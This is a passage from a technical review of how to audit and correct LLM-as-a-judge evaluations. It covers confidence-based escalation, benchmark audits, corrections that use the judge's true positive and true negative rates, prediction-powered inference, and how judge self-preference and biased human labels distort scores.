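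The random sample should include some answers that code has already graded, because an error in the answer key won't show up as a disagreement. The sample cannot reveal mistakes that the reviewers also miss, so the audit needs planted errors as well.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Evaluators can also use the judge's confidence to choose which cases to review. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with a cheap judge that compares two answers. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. A human reviewer could then decide the pairs left without a verdict.

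The researchers set the thresholds using pairs that people have already judged. They start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step, calculating at each step how often the judge might disagree with people on the pairs it decides. To allow for chance, they use a figure higher than the observed rate. For example, 10 disagreements in 200 pairs is 5%, but the true rate could easily be nearly 8%, so they use the higher figure. They stop lowering the threshold before that figure exceeds the evaluator's chosen limit.

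A judge's own confidence is unreliable because models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt the judge five times, each time with examples of one person's preferences, and average the results. If these simulated people disagree, confidence is low. On one dataset, this cut GPT-4's average calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its actual agreement with people) from 0.217 to 0.095.

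In a test on pairs of summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement with the human majority. The system decided 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 never met the target when it decided every pair. When the researchers treated GPT-4's stated probabilities as accurate, it decided 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of the splits.

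The guarantee covers agreement with people, not correctness, so a judge that chooses a polished wrong answer counts as reliable if most people prefer that answer too. The guarantee is also an average, which can hide lower agreement on pairs that include the judge's own answers. If those pairs are a fifth of the total, a judge could agree with people on only 70% of them and 95% of the rest, and overall agreement would still be 90%. A random audit of the confident verdicts, with results broken down by model, would reveal the difference.

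### What audits of real pipelines could establish

In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) combined code, judges and people to build a benchmark of 53,368 claims about 80 databases. They began with about 11,000 questions from an older benchmark, BIRD, each with a database query that answers it. They used code to select the queries that combine a lot of data and return at most ten records, and ran them to get exact answers. GPT-5 used the answers to write claims that the data supports, contradicts or cannot settle.

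Three LLM judges from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral then checked every claim. The researchers excluded OpenAI's models because GPT-5 had written the claims. Each judge answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the label was correct, and whether the claim made sense on its own. For claims that the data cannot settle, the judges also answered a question about the claim's category and another about whether it gave away the database's structure. The researchers discarded any claim that at least one judge objected to, which removed about 14% of the claims.

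To test the panel, annotators labelled 150 claims by hand and found problems in four. The panel discarded all four, but with so few cases, the result is compatible with the panel catching only 40% of such claims. None of the 150 claims was wrongly marked as true or false, so the test couldn't show whether the panel would catch that error.

The same test is more informative about the claims the panel kept. If the panel removed 14% of this sample too, about 130 claims remained, and none had a known problem. An error rate above about 2% among the kept claims is therefore unlikely, though 2% of the benchmark would still be more than 1,000 claims. The test also suggests that many objections were false alarms. The panel rejected the labels of 5.6% of all claims, which would be about eight in a sample of 150. Theologitis and colleagues accepted false alarms and told the judges to object when unsure.

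Neither the panel nor this test was designed to catch errors inherited from BIRD. If a question asks about Seattle but its query looks up Portland, the judges compare the claim with the answer for the wrong city, so they have no reason to disagree. The researchers drew their test questions from a part of BIRD that others had already cleaned.

*ATOD* checked its judge differently. The benchmark has 1,000 synthetic conversations in which an assistant handles several linked requests, such as booking a flight and then a dinner for after it lands. Claude Sonnet 4 planned, wrote, labelled and checked the conversations, and one author screened the results. Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these checks are not independent.

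One author then reviewed 2,880 of the judge's decisions from 100 conversations, half of medium difficulty and half complex, and agreed with 94.0% of them. Agreement was 96.8% on whether one request depended on another but only 81.6% on whether an unprompted suggestion was helpful, with about 35 disagreements in 190 decisions. Because so few of the decisions were about suggestions, the lower agreement on them has little effect on the overall figure.

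Even 94% agreement leaves room for large errors in a ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with an agreement rate of r can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 1 − r. At 94%, that is 6 percentage points in either direction, so the judge could reverse the order of two models up to 12 points apart. Separate true positive and true negative rates for each model would narrow this range of error, but the *ATOD* audit divided conversations by difficulty instead.

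In the audit, the author also assessed whether each of the judge's decisions was acceptable. The labelling experiments with GPT-4's suggestions showed that people who see a model's verdict first tend to adopt it.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced Claude with Qwen3-32B as judge. Their system's score for detecting users' goals fell by 1.8 points on medium conversations and 3.4 on complex ones. Two competing systems already led theirs by 0.6 and 2.6 points on complex conversations, so a 3.4-point change could affect a ranking. But the researchers did not rescore the competitors with Qwen, so the swap cannot show whether Claude favoured any system.

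*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 581 questions about the files on three simulated personal computers. People wrote some of the questions about their own files, and language models drafted the rest. Annotators edited and filtered both kinds, then recorded the page, table cell or passage that supports each answer, so an auditor can open and check that evidence without reading anyone's explanation.

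These records suit a stratified audit, which draws a separate random sample from each group of questions. Comparing human-written questions with model-drafted ones would show whether reviewers miss more errors in the models' drafts. Sampling factual questions separately from questions about a user's habits would keep good results in an easy group from hiding problems in a harder one. For some questions, reviewers would need to look beyond the cited evidence, because another file might contradict it.

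### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If an audit measures how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, evaluators can correct its score with the equation that Jain, Ahmed and colleagues fitted to their 14 judges. For one judge, with p as the share of a model's answers that are correct and q as the share that the judge accepts, it is

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for p, with TPR and TNR as the judge's true positive and true negative rates, gives

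p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and shows that uncorrected scores usually overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. With a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, the raw score is too high for any model that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any model above that.

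Self-preference makes these error rates differ between models. Suppose a judge grades its own answers and those of an unrelated model, and each model answered 800 of 1,100 questions correctly, or 72.7%. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from either model. It rejects 60% of the unrelated model's wrong answers but only 40% of its own.

| | Unrelated model | Judge's own model |
|---|---|---|
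| Correct answers accepted | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 180 |
| Raw score | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Corrected with pooled rates | 66.7% | 78.8% |

Correcting each score with the judge's error rates for that model restores the tie. The unrelated model's corrected score is (0.800 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.727. The corrected score for the judge's own model is (0.8545 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.2545 / 0.35, also about 0.727.

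Pooling the two models' labels gives a TNR of 50% for both and increases the false lead from 5.5 points to 12.1. With shared rates, the correction divides the raw gap by TPR + TNR − 1, here 0.45, so it magnifies any favouritism along with any real difference. Auditors therefore have to sample each model's answers separately.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct option. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a model can reach the right option through poor reasoning.

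| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Both corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Each corrected with its own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using shared rates turned Gemma's lead over Qwen into an apparently certain defeat. Separate rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful because Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Family preference did not cause the reversal, since Gemma 4 31B, a judge from Gemma's own family, also put Qwen ahead.

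Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's TPR + TNR − 1 for each model, with its margin of error, and the difference between models. A large difference is a warning against using the same error rates for every model, but a small one does not prove that doing so is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, yet shared rates gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that can allow the judge's error rates to vary between groups of outputs.

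### When the audit labels are biased

The correction makes the judge's score match the reviewers' labels, so any fluency bias in those labels also affects the result. Suppose the judge's own model in the earlier example also writes more fluently than the other model. Reviewers accept every correct answer from both models, plus 30% of the fluent model's 300 wrong answers and 10% of the other model's. According to the audit, the fluent model is right on 890 questions (80.9%) and the other on 830 (75.5%).

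The correction will produce those scores even with separate rates for each model. The false lead is 5.5 points, the same as in the raw scores.

The judge can also look better than it is. If it accepted all 90 of the fluent wrong answers that the reviewers accepted, those count as correct decisions. Its measured TNR on that model rises from 40% to 57%, although its verdicts have not changed:

(0.8545 + 0.571 − 1) / (0.955 + 0.571 − 1) = 0.809

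Planted errors can help because they measure the reviewers' own TNR. If reviewers reject 70% of planted errors that resemble the fluent model's mistakes, evaluators can apply the same formula to the reviewers' labels:

(0.809 + 0.70 − 1) / (1 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.727

This correction recovers the true score only if reviewers miss planted and real errors at the same rate. With 40 planted errors, a true negative rate (TNR) of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A small planted set is therefore more reliable for detecting a serious bias than for correcting it.

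Biased labels also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusts a judge's rankings for its preference for longer answers. The adjustment helped on LLMBar, where the human labels do not favour longer answers, and hurt on two datasets where the reference rankings do. The reference ranking in one of them, Nectar, came from GPT-4, which favours detailed answers. The scores alone cannot show whether longer answers in Nectar are really better or the reference has the same bias as the judge.

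### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction, prediction-powered inference, does not estimate the judge's two error rates. It measures how far the judge's average verdict is from the reviewers' average on the audited answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's score on all the answers:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers − (judge's pass rate on audited answers − reviewers' pass rate on audited answers)

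Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, it accepts 81% and reviewers accept 74%. The judge's rate is 7 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 73%.

A refined version gives the judge less influence when its verdicts are a poor guide to the reviewers':

estimate = reviewers' pass rate on audited answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on audited answers)

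Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, while setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Evaluators choose the value that gives the smallest margin of error. In Fiedler's biology test, the refined method was the only one to put Gemma ahead. With the same number of labels as the separate-rates correction, it estimated a lead of 14.2 points, still well above the true 4.8.

The choice between the two corrections depends mainly on where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues show that it goes wrong when the labels come from an older set with a different share of correct answers. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, and 75% of the answers in the older set are correct. The judge accepts exactly 75% of them, so it appears to need no adjustment. If only half of the new answers are correct, the judge accepts 60%,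 and prediction-powered inference leaves the score at 60%. The formula with TPR and TNR gives the right result:

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50

That formula is valid only if the judge's error rates have not changed. They may change if a new model writes more persuasively or belongs to the same model family as the judge. A fresh random audit of each model avoids both problems, and prediction-powered inference then makes better use of the audit's labels.

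### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators who have to label a random sample for every model could ignore the judge and report only the reviewers' results. The table compares the margins of error for the two models in the earlier example, with 200 random human labels per model and a very large number of judge verdicts.

| Method | Unrelated model | Judge's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.2 points | ±6.2 points |
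| Correction with TPR and TNR | ±8.0 points | ±12.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, refined | ±4.9 points | ±5.5 points |

Correcting this judge with TPR and TNR is worse than ignoring it, because dividing by a small number magnifies the uncertainty in the measured rates. Lee and colleagues calculate that if TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be worthwhile, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct.

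None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on a different set of comparisons, AlpacaEval. Evaluators can reduce the number of labels they need by starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, estimating the error rate on each kind, and then labelling more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty.

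The refined form of prediction-powered inference needs somewhat fewer human labels than human labelling alone for the same precision. With many judge verdicts, the share of human labels it avoids equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In this example, that share is 37.5% for the unrelated model and about 20% for the judge's own model. Favouritism therefore makes a judge less useful even after evaluators have corrected for it.

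Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can save at most half of the human labels if it is no more accurate than the model it assesses. An audit that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge, however many verdicts it gives. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. It matters less when the judge can compare answers with a verified key.

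### Tests of the whole workflow

The closest studies each test or describe only part of the workflow. Theologitis and colleagues used code, a panel and human labels, but did not rebuild the benchmark without one of them to see what it contributed. Jung and colleagues compared several ways of passing cases between judges, but used no deterministic checks and did not separately audit the confident verdicts. Lee and colleagues tested corrections on labels they assumed were correct, as did Fiedler.

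*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for combining judges with deterministic checks, but does not evaluate the judge it proposes. All the models in the paper come from one family. People scored only 15 of the 54 sets of code in its quality test, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39.

Komarla and Szymanski describe a fuller workflow, in which the judge comes from a different family from the model that wrote the output and uses at least as much reasoning as that model. People and the judge score each quality separately, and experts concentrate on the qualities where their average scores differ most. This is a practical use of scarce experts, but a small gap does not show that the judge is reliable. A judge that wrongly accepts ten answers and wrongly rejects ten others has the same average as an accurate reviewer, and a judge that shares the reviewers' bias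 can also match their average.

A direct test would start with answers that proofs or executed code have already shown to be right or wrong. The answers would come from several models, including some from the judges' own families, and some of the wrong answers would be fluent and others clumsy. Researchers would hide the true labels and run the full workflow, then rerun it with a different step removed each time. They would mainly measure the error in each model's score and in the gaps between models. Every version would need the same number of human hours, because extra human labels could improve a version's results regardless of its other steps.
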